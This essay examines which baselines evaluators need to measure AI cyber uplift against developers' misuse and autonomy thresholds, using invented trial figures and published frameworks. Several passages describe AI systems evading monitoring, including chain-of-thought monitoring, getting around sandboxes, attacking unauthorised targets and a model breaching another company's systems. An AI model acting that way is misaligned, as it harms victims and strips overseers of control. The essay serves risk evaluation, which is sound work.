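# Choosing the comparison baseline for AI cyber uplift in misuse and autonomy judgments

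## What cyber uplift is measured against

Cyber uplift is how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves a person's ability to attack computer systems. When AI developers and government institutes decide which safeguards a new model needs, they try to measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

Many current models can also run as agents, taking a goal, issuing commands, reading the results and continuing with little or no human direction. Evaluators therefore have a second question to answer, which is how much of an attack still needs a person. The same trial can help answer both questions, but only if evaluators compare its results with the right baseline, the result they subtract from the one they care about.

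The word "uplift" does not specify a baseline. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it most commonly means a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The guidelines avoid the colloquial label for studies that measure this change because it leaves open the study design, the direction of the effect and the estimand (the quantity a study sets out to estimate).

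### One intrusion, three conditions

Suppose evaluators build a copy of a small company's network, with a known weakness in its web server. The task is to read a protected file on a database server behind the web server within eight hours. A person can attempt this without the AI system under test. An agent can attempt it with no human input after someone types in the goal. Or a person can attempt it with the AI system, by asking it questions, handing it pieces of the work or directing it as an agent. If evaluators test enough people and run the agent enough times under the same rules, they can estimate a success rate for each condition. The figures below are invented.

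| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H, human-alone condition | Success rate of people without the AI system under test | 5% |
| A, agent-alone condition | Success rate of the agent with a goal and no further human help | 40% |
| T, human-and-agent condition | Success rate of people who use or direct the AI system | 50% |
| T minus H, misuse uplift | T compared with H | 45 points |
| T minus A, operator's contribution | T compared with A | 10 points |

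Misuse uplift is how much better an attacker does with the AI system than without it. The operator's contribution is how much better the operator and the system do together than the system does alone.

Both differences come from one trial and use the same T, but T minus H is more than four times T minus A. The 35-point gap between them equals A minus H, the agent's lead over an unaided person. The ratios follow the same pattern, with T ten times H but only 1.25 times A.

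If the agent succeeds in 5% of its runs instead of 40%, and H and T stay the same, misuse uplift is still 45 points. The operator's contribution rises from 10 points to 45, because the attack now depends on having both a person and a model. A trial that measured only H and T would give identical results in both cases, although the agent in the first case could succeed in 40% of its runs without an operator.

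### Who the person is, and what "alone" means

H and T depend on the people in the trial as well as on the AI system. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND, a research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The trial divided 157 participants equally between groups with and without AI tools. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The uplift estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant, so the gap between novices and technical participants is weak evidence that novices gain more. It does show why a figure for T minus H needs a description of the operator.

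Nearly all participants in that trial failed the harder attack chains with or without AI, so H and T were both close to zero. The difference between them therefore gives very little information about how much the models helped people progress through the chains.

Operators bring experience with AI to T as well as skill at hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 entrants in a live university contest who were given an AI assistant that logged their conversations. Users with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, against 27% for users with little. Among participants who knew little about hacking, 91% of those who knew a good deal about AI solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those who knew little about AI. These groups are small and the participants rated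 their own expertise, but a trial that recruits "novices" without asking about their experience with AI may be mixing operators with quite different values of T.

The person in the human-alone condition works without the AI system under test but keeps ordinary tools such as web search, public documentation and freely available hacking software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes uplift studies as comparisons with a relevant baseline and gives internet access as its example. If evaluators gave web search only to the AI group, the uplift attributed to the model (T minus H) would include help that the control group could have got from a search engine.

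An agent working alone also depends on people, since somebody has to install it, pay for it and state the goal. After the RAND trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on newer models than the trial had used (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only to work around processes that had hung. That is close to an agent-alone result, though a strict evaluator would count each intervention as human help and either disallow it or report it.

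### The precedent in research on human-AI teams

Researchers studying how people work with AI in other fields had already faced the problem of two baselines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper separates "human augmentation", a gain over the human alone, from "human-AI synergy", a gain over whichever of the two did better alone. In the notation used here, augmentation is T minus H, and synergy is T minus the larger of H and A. When the agent outperforms the unaided person, synergy equals the operator's contribution.

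Both averages are given as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. The average for human-AI combinations was 0.64 when compared with humans alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 when compared with the better of the human or the AI alone (interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, AI helped people, but the stronger of the two working alone got better results than the combination.

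Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the combination 69%. AI access raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the combination was 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%, which was 9 points above people alone and 17 above the AI alone. In the meta-analysis's pooled results, the combination likewise did worse than the better party alone where the AI was stronger, and better where the human was stronger. The suggested explanation, which the meta-analysis did not test, is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

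Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and found much the same result. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those effect sizes, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the combinations underperformed the better of human or AI alone by 0.35. *AutoAnalysis* cautions that the experiments that tested the AI alone may differ from the rest in other ways.

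The averages should not be applied to hacking. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is very different from an operator directing an agent through a network. Results also varied widely between experiments in both analyses. But T minus A may be negative in hacking too, and there are signs of this. Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents on the university contest's challenges, and the best agent scored enough points for second place among the human teams. The assisted players were often held back by their own poor prompting and failure to provide context. The comparison of T with A is rough, since only 41 of the 95 entrants took part in the study, and there was no human-alone condition.

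### Capability thresholds and the risks behind them

Evaluators measure these quantities largely because decisions depend on them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must test further, add safeguards or restrict a model. Several large developers have published thresholds for hacking. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of such developers, and its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds two core types among these thresholds.

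A misuse threshold concerns how much a model helps a malicious person, typically someone with limited hacking skill, while an autonomous-operation threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention, up to a complete attack. The autonomous-operation threshold matters separately because skilled operators are scarce and need rest, whereas autonomous systems could work on many targets at once without pause.

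Thresholds can also be comparative or absolute. A comparative threshold requires a difference from a baseline, such as a success rate at least 20 percentage points above H. An absolute threshold requires a level of performance, such as a 40% success rate on a stated task, regardless of what anyone else can do.

Loss of control is the risk from an AI system acting against or beyond what its developer or user authorised. It is easy to confuse with autonomous operation. An agent that breaks into a bank on a criminal's instructions, with no help after the first message, operates autonomously, but this is misuse because the agent is doing what its user asked. If a security firm tells the same agent to test one server and it attacks a neighbouring company instead, that is loss of control in this sense, because nobody authorised the attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the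 term for more serious scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

That report says such a scenario requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. A high value of A is evidence about capabilities, since it shows what an agent can do when asked, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would do it unasked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats propensity (how often and why systems use capabilities that undermine control) as a separate subject of study. It adds that people could also deliberately cause loss of control by releasing highly agentic systems.

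### Test formats and elicitation

Most figures for H, A and T come from one of two kinds of exercise. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the contestant has to recover a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable system. Tang and colleagues studied a 24-hour contest with 17 newly written challenges in areas such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). A flag is right or wrong no matter who submits it, which makes the format convenient for comparing people, agents and pairs. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that the challenge gives the model an explicit objective, which a real attacker may lack, and that a model may have seen published solutions during training. New challenges reduce the second problem.

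A cyber range is a simulated network in which evaluators can safely observe a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one named "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, because even expert capture-the-flag challenges test skills in isolation. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. These are values of A measured on small networks that have no defenders and where the attacker already has a foothold. They are also imprecise, since 6 successes in 10 independent runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

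Any value of A also depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing budget that evaluators supply to bring out a model's full ability. In the university contest, agents that could install software and type commands freely did much better than agents with a fixed set of tools, even on the same underlying models. Each agent also had up to three attempts per challenge, with more money to spend on each new attempt. Limiting agents to one attempt could only have lowered their scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside parties have reportedly built better software around some models and gotten stronger hacking performance from them than pre-release testing had measured.

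Poor elicitation distorts the two differences unequally. Suppose evaluators in the invented trial gave the unaided agent poor tools and recorded A as 25% instead of 40%, while the people had good ones and T stayed at 50%. Misuse uplift would still be 45 points, but the operator's contribution would appear to be 25 points instead of 10, overstating how much the attack needs a skilled person. If the people had the poor tools too, T would probably also fall, and the trial would understate misuse uplift.

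## Reading a threshold to find the comparison it needs

A single trial can measure misuse uplift, the operator's contribution and the agent's own success rate, but a threshold judgment usually depends on only one of them. Developers rarely say which one, so an evaluator has to work it out from the wording of the threshold. Four questions are usually enough to identify it.

1. Is the threshold comparative or absolute? "Uplift", "beyond", "relative to" and "additional" signal a difference between two results. "Can execute" signals a level of performance.
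2. Who is the operator? It may be a novice, a trained hacker, a small organisation or nobody at all. The answer decides whom evaluators recruit for H and T.
3. What is the stated baseline? This means the tools that the unaided person may use, and their date. If the developer states none, evaluators have to choose one and write it down.
4. How much human involvement does the threshold allow? "Without human intervention" rules out any help after the goal, while "assistance" presupposes a person who does part of the work.

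An evaluator can answer nearly all of these from one biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. A model is High for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual help in creating known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and sets the baseline at unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The evaluator therefore knows that the judgment needs T minus H, whom to recruit and what the control group may use, but not how large the effect must be. Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

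The quantity evaluators need depends on the threshold. In the invented intrusion trial, H was 5%, A was 40% and T was 50%. If the threshold is a success rate at least 20 points above that of an unaided novice, evaluators compare T with H, and the model crosses it because the difference is 45 points. If the threshold is a 50% success rate with no human help after the goal is set, they need A, and the model falls short. If it is a 50% success rate for a novice who uses the model, they need only T, and the model just reaches it. A threshold can also be based on comparing the agent with people who are not using it, such as expert hackers, in which case evaluators need A minus H.

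Many thresholds join two routes with "or". Each route needs its own four answers, because a model can cross the threshold by one route while falling far short on the other.

### The cyber thresholds of six developers

OpenAI's cyber thresholds date from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" that framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and early evidence suggested that a model named Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite already in progress.

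The rewritten framework does not appear to have come out by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) described a framework that OpenAI was still developing for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), also from OpenAI, covers sandboxing, monitoring and incident response. Anyone making a judgment would therefore check for a successor, then start from the 2025 wording if there is none. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

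Anthropic's position has changed more. In a February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum listed an Anthropic threshold for models able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Eleven days later, Anthropic put version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for producing known chemical and biological weapons, developing novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of these is defined by hacking ability, and the policy appears to have no separate cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, but no new threshold for cyber.

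Anthropic may still have cyber duties under statutes such as California's, whose definitions it deals with in separate compliance documents. Its policy also shows that a developer can specify both the actor and the baseline in a threshold. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and the suggested baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

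The thresholds below for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft use the wording the Forum reproduced in February 2026. An evaluator should check whether the company has revised its wording since then. Several of these thresholds mention zero-days, which are security flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Threshold | Comparative or absolute | Operator | Stated baseline | Human involvement allowed | Result needed |
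|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Both: removing "existing bottlenecks" is comparative, automating attacks is absolute | None named | None beyond "existing" | No explicit limit; "automating" implies little | T minus H for bottlenecks, A for automation |
| OpenAI, Critical, by developing zero-day exploits | Absolute | None | None | None | A on exploit development |
| OpenAI, Critical, by carrying out whole attacks | Absolute | Only someone to set the goal | None | A high-level goal | A on complete attacks |
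| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | Apparently no separate cyber threshold | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Comparative: enough uplift for "additional expected harm" | None named | None named | No limit | T minus H, converted into expected harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1: compromise of a well-protected corporate network | Absolute | None | None | "Automated", with no further limit | A |
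| Meta, Cyber 2: exploitation of critical zero-days | Absolute, with a race against defenders | None | The time defenders take to find and patch the flaw | "Automated", with no further limit | A, with the time each exploit takes |
| Meta, Cyber 3: widespread damage from scaled fraud | Absolute outcome | None | None | No limit | A forecast of damage |
| Microsoft, low level | Absolute: cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack | None named | None | No limit | A and T, to rule out that ability |
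| Amazon | Comparative: "material uplift" | Moderately skilled person | Other public research and tools | The operator takes part; exploitation becomes automated | T minus H |

At Microsoft's low level, a model can gather public information about threats but do little more. It leaves that level once it can meaningfully plan or execute an attack, and evaluators then need to ask the same four questions about the higher levels.

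Amazon's wording comes closest to specifying a trial. In it, the operator has roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, and the baseline is other publicly available research and tools. A success rate alone cannot show whether a model meets Google DeepMind's threshold, because expected harm also depends on how many people would attack and how much damage each attack would do.

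### How far the thresholds converge

The Frontier Model Forum found an "emerging consensus" in its members' thresholds, which it said converge on "non-expert uplift" and "autonomous cyberattack". It based this finding on discussions among the companies that wrote the frameworks. The wordings in the table are less alike than the finding suggests, and the companies agree more about which dangers matter than about what a test should measure. Amazon's threshold describes a moderately skilled operator, who is more capable than a non-expert. Google DeepMind names no operator, and Meta's three thresholds do not mention uplift.

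The Forum observes that companies describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without saying how large it must be. Two evaluators could therefore find the same 15-point difference and reach opposite judgments. The Forum also notes that the companies have no common standard for a well-protected target, and that their frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may gain less from a model but could do the most harm.

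The Forum leaves open whether uplift should mean a large gain for one attacker or a small gain for many, and the choice can reverse a judgment. Suppose a model raises the success rate of 100,000 would-be attackers by 2 percentage points, and each makes one attempt. That adds about 2,000 successful attacks, although a trial of ordinary size would probably not detect a 2-point difference. A 45-point gain for a single criminal group would be easy to detect in a trial, but might add only a few successful attacks.

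### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition's two examples are automating complete operations against reasonably hardened (well-protected) targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities.

A bottleneck exists only by comparison with what attackers can do now, so this part of the definition requires both H and T. But success rates may not be enough, because the definition is about scale. Suppose a three-person gang attempts two intrusions a month without the model and twenty with it, and half of its attempts succeed either way. T minus H is zero, although the gang now breaks into ten networks a month instead of one. To judge whether a bottleneck has gone, evaluators also need to record how many attacks an operator can run in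 a given time.

OpenAI names no baseline for cyber. The 2021 date in its biological threshold also appears in the framework's criteria for choosing which risks to track, where OpenAI asks whether an outcome was already possible with existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021". An evaluator could use that date for the High cyber threshold, or a baseline that moves as public tools improve, but either would be the evaluator's own choice.

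The two automated routes call for A, but OpenAI does not say how much human involvement they allow. For example, it does not say whether an agent has automated an attack if someone had to work around a hung process, as in the tests by Sperisen and colleagues.

Critical is clearer on this point. A model reaches it if, "without human intervention", it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". Both routes need A, but on different tasks. A model could be excellent at finding flaws and writing exploits but unable to move through a network, so a test of one ability provides little evidence about the other. AISI's simulated networks also have no defenders, so completing one does not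 show that a model can beat a hardened target.

When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it said that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than the threshold's wording, "without human intervention". An operator who corrected the agent at every tenth step would be intervening but not guiding each step. OpenAI's phrase is an explanation for the public and does not replace the threshold, whatever evidence supported the rating, so an evaluator should still test against the stricter wording.

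A also affects which safeguards OpenAI needs. Under the framework, High cyber capability requires safeguards against malicious users before external release, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. In internal use, a model that can hack might get around the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI links this risk to "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI is still studying that ability and has not yet set thresholds for it.

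OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model is safe by showing that it cannot carry out such tasks autonomously. That argument requires A to be low, but OpenAI accepts that any one-off test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Under its framework, OpenAI considers other developers' models when deciding on safeguards. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. This doesn't change the model's capability rating, so an evaluator who lowers the rating because a rival's model is just as good is misapplying the framework.

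### The tiers OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53. It applies to smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

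It has three tiers for cyber offence. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to publicly available resources. In a trial, that help would produce a T minus H close to zero, as long as the control group had those resources. But Tier 1 also includes "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods, so a model could produce a sizeable T minus H and still belong in the lowest tier.

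Tier 2 repeats most of the High wording but adds at the start that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This makes the threshold explicitly comparative and specifies who is using the model. A trial of individual novices would be a poor match, because members of a small organisation can divide the work and may include someone with real skill. Evaluators would need to compare teams with and without the model. OpenAI again states no baseline for the tier, though the public resources in Tier 1 are the obvious candidate.

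Tier 3 is almost the same as Critical. The examples include self-directed campaigns and sustained operations without human intervention, so evaluators need A. If they can't measure A well, a model may still be placed in the tier, because OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

The loss-of-control tiers instead compare the model with human experts. At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but falls short of experts, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. At Tier 2, it is broadly equivalent to an expert on long and complex tasks, and it can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitors can no longer reliably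 detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement.

These tiers compare a model working without a human operator to human experts. The relevant difference is A minus H, with experts in the human-alone condition, and T isn't needed. In the invented trial, A was 35 points above H, but the people working alone succeeded only 5% of the time. If experts had succeeded 70% of the time, the same agent would have been 30 points below them. Even a good measurement of A minus H would answer only half of the question, because evaluators also have to find out how often monitors fail to catch the model.

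OpenAI's definition of loss of control also covers more than unauthorised action. It includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which seems to cover an agent that steals on its user's orders. An evaluator who sees "loss of control" in a regulatory document should check whether the term includes agents that are following orders.

### Cyberattacks in the European Code and SB 53

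The European Code and SB 53 point evaluators towards different measurements. OpenAI's document for satisfying both defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A model could do this by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or by greatly increasing an attack's impact through automation and scale. Lower barriers are a matter of misuse uplift, T minus H, while attacks that run at scale without operators are a matter of A. OpenAI's wording for the Code is broad enough to cover both measurements.

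California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is narrower on cyberattacks because its definition requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal with little skill asks a model for advice, types every command himself and breaks into a power company. The model may have raised his chance of success from almost nothing to one in two, and a framework concerned with barriers to entry would count that. But a person oversaw every step, so the attack seems to fall outside SB 53's definition. If the same criminal types in a goal and leaves an agent to do the rest unsupervised, the attack seems to fall within it.

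A high value of A shows that the second scenario is possible, but A doesn't quite match the legal test. Evaluators measure A by withholding human help, and an agent can succeed without help while a person watches the whole attack, ready to stop it. Whether a criminal's supervision of his own attack counts as "meaningful human oversight" is a legal question that experiments can't settle. For a formal judgment, evaluators should work directly from the statute and the Code, since a company's compliance document is only the company's interpretation of them.

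### Autonomy thresholds and the operator's contribution

Most of the autonomous-operation thresholds above are absolute. OpenAI's Critical level, its Tier 3 for cyber offence and Meta's Cyber 1 all describe something a system does, regardless of how well people do it. Evaluators need A itself to judge whether a system meets these thresholds.

Two of the texts compare an AI system with people. Meta's Cyber 2 requires a system to exploit flaws before defenders can find and patch them, so the defenders' speed matters as well as the agent's success. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers compare a model with human experts. In both cases the people work separately from the agent, and neither company needs to know how much an operator would add.

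None of the wordings considered here sets a threshold on T minus A, which is reasonable because this difference cannot distinguish a strong agent from a weak one. It is zero whether A and T are both 2% or both 90%, although the agent at 90% is very dangerous. A rule that a model becomes autonomous once its operator contributes less than 5 percentage points would classify both agents as autonomous.

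The closest these texts come to T minus A is a limit on human involvement. OpenAI allows "only a high level desired goal", and the Frontier Model Forum says some thresholds cover mostly automated attacks "with minimal human intervention". These limits restrict how much input a person gives, whereas T minus A measures how much that input achieves. An operator who sends two short messages during an eight-hour attack has intervened very little, but if those messages raise the success rate from 10% to 60%, the operator has contributed 50 percentage points.

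In that example, evaluators can use the difference as a diagnostic by looking at what the two messages contained. If the messages supplied a hacking technique that the agent did not know, the agent lacks a skill, and A may be a fair estimate. If they only reminded it to save its notes, better software could probably do the same job, and the agent's real ability may be much closer to 60% than to 10%. In that case, evaluators should improve the setup and measure A again, because the threshold still depends on A.

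### When AI strengthens people before it automates attacks

Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI's High threshold "requires 'automating'", although AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates anything. If A in the invented trial fell to 5% while H stayed at 5% and T at 50%, an evaluator who reads High as a test of automation would look at A and conclude that the model is below the threshold.

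The best reply is that "including" ordinarily introduces examples, so automating an attack is one way to remove a bottleneck and there may be others, such as giving a few mediocre hackers the skills of experts. Other parts of the framework support this reading. OpenAI describes its thresholds as covering what a system might help someone do as well as what it might do alone, and it defines the cyber category partly as the ability to assist in developing tools. In its regulatory document, OpenAI also puts "substantial capability uplift" before the same list of examples.

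I find the reply persuasive as a reading of the text, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Both of OpenAI's examples begin with "automating", and the framework describes the danger as "significantly automating and scaling" existing attacks. The testing procedure has a similar emphasis. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations before deployment, and if the results stay below preset levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High. Work with human experts is part of the "deep dives", which the group can request but does not have to. Automated tests can measure A but cannot directly measure T, so a model that makes people much more capable could pass routine testing even if everyone agreed that High was meant to include it.

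Stein-Perlman is fairly relaxed about the stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before large-scale misuse, and a company can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers. That reassurance is weaker if the first serious attack is large, and it does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

The sequence he worried about is also less likely for the strongest models now that OpenAI has rated Astra as Critical. It remains possible for weaker models, and for attacks that depend on tasks agents still do badly. An evaluator judging the High threshold can guard against it by measuring T minus H even when A is low.

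Amazon's threshold has a similar gap, although it clearly specifies the operator and baseline. The operator must become able both to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation, so someone who used a model to find dozens of flaws but exploited each by hand would apparently not meet it. Google DeepMind's uplift level avoids this problem because it does not mention automation, but it gives evaluators much less guidance on whom to test and what to compare them with.

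## Choosing the baseline for a misuse judgment

Most misuse thresholds require measuring T minus H, but few specify who the attacker is or what he may use without the model. Evaluators then have to settle both before the trial starts, and their choices can determine whether the model crosses the threshold. They also have to decide how the group with the model may use it, which can matter just as much.

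### The attacker's skill

Suppose evaluators run the invented intrusion trial with three kinds of people, first on the original network and then on one with better defences. The figures for novices on the original network are the same as before, and the other figures are also invented.

| Attacker | H, original network | T, original network | T minus H | H, harder network | T, harder network | T minus H |
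|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 50% | 45 points | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| Technically trained | 30% | 65% | 35 points | 2% | 15% | 13 points |
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

On the original network the novice gains most, because the expert already succeeds four times in five and has little room to improve. On the harder network the novice fails with or without the model, but the expert gains 30 points. An evaluator who tested only novices on the harder network, or only experts on the original one, would conclude that the model adds little.

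Evaluators therefore need to choose the attacker and the task together. For novices, a useful task is one they rarely manage unaided but might manage with help. For experts, evaluators can use harder targets or measure something other than success. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of such measures. One of the AI developer Magic's thresholds includes a tenfold cut in an expert's cost of discovering new zero-days. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, though OpenAI later dropped the measure.

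There is some experimental evidence that weaker attackers gain more, at least on easy tasks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight small attack tasks. (A script kiddie is a low-skilled, opportunistic attacker.) With AI-written code, participants got 0.88 steps further on average than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which treated each task as one data point, estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would outperform a person without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% includes 50%, which would mean no effect.

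Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of that could be regression to the mean if the researchers ranked people by the same attempts they then compared, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

In one large hacking contest, whether AI appeared to help weaker or stronger teams more depended on the measure. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. It reports that 73.3% of the AI teams that attempted a challenge solved at least one, against 46% of the human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across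 all participants, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. This suggests that AI helped weaker teams more. However, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones in the same contest.

Ratios can mislead because a larger ratio can reflect a smaller absolute gain. A team that goes from solving 5% of challenges to 16% improves 3.2 times, or by 11 percentage points, while a team that goes from 50% to 84.5% improves 1.69 times, or by 34.5 points. Most comparative thresholds don't specify whether uplift is a ratio or a difference, so evaluators should report H and T beside any ratio. The contest was also not randomised, so teams that came with an agent may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The figures come from a company that sells hacking exercises.

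An attacker's technical skill may also be a poor measure of the risk he poses. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question its value after analysing 832 accounts involved in misuse of Anthropic's models. Only the most skilled attackers could once work through every stage of an attack, but Anthropic found that less skilled attackers now can too. The attackers Anthropic caught may not resemble the ones it missed. Still, the assumption that novices never attempt complete attacks no longer looks like a safe reason to exclude them from a trial of such attacks.

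If the threshold does not name an attacker, it makes sense to test novices and technically trained people separately. There are many more novices, but trained people are more likely to show some uplift on harder tasks. Experts are worth adding when the threshold concerns novel attacks or hardened targets.

### The tools the human-alone group keeps

Both groups in a trial keep the same ordinary tools, and what counts as ordinary greatly affects the result. In the table below, T stays at 50% for simplicity, and each row adds something to the row above it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it.

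| What the human-alone group may use | H | T minus H |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software already on the test machine | 2% | 48 points |
| Web search, documentation and free hacking tools | 5% | 45 points |
| A chatbot from 2023 | 8% | 42 points |
| A current open-weight model running as an agent | 35% | 15 points |
| The latest model from a rival developer | 48% | 2 points |

The model would cross a 20-point threshold in the first three rows but not in the last two, even though the model is the same in every row.

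The baseline in the first row is unrealistic because any attacker can use a search engine. The second is the usual choice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that uplift studies typically compare a model, openly or implicitly, with what people can find on the internet. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard, defining AI's marginal risk in hacking as the threats it introduces or amplifies "beyond traditional attack methods".

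A baseline without AI differs from a pre-AI baseline because it can include today's conventional tools. If evaluators give the control group only the tools of 2021, T minus H includes every improvement since then in scanners, exploit databases and other conventional software, and they would wrongly attribute those improvements to the model. Giving the control group current conventional tools avoids that problem and is easier than reconstructing the internet as it was five years ago.

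Keeping AI out of the human-alone condition takes some effort, because search engines now show AI-written answers and people who hack for practice often use chatbots. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) compared one student who had never done any hacking, working with an agentic framework, with 29 people who had tried the same challenges from an Austrian contest. Only 31% of the 29 said they had no experience of integrating AI into their work. They were also far more experienced at hacking than the student, so the gap in results reflects both the AI framework and the difference in skill. Schachner and Wachter treat the work as a case study and ran no significance tests, which seems right. Evaluators can learn something from it about how a beginner uses an agent, but it provides neither H nor T.

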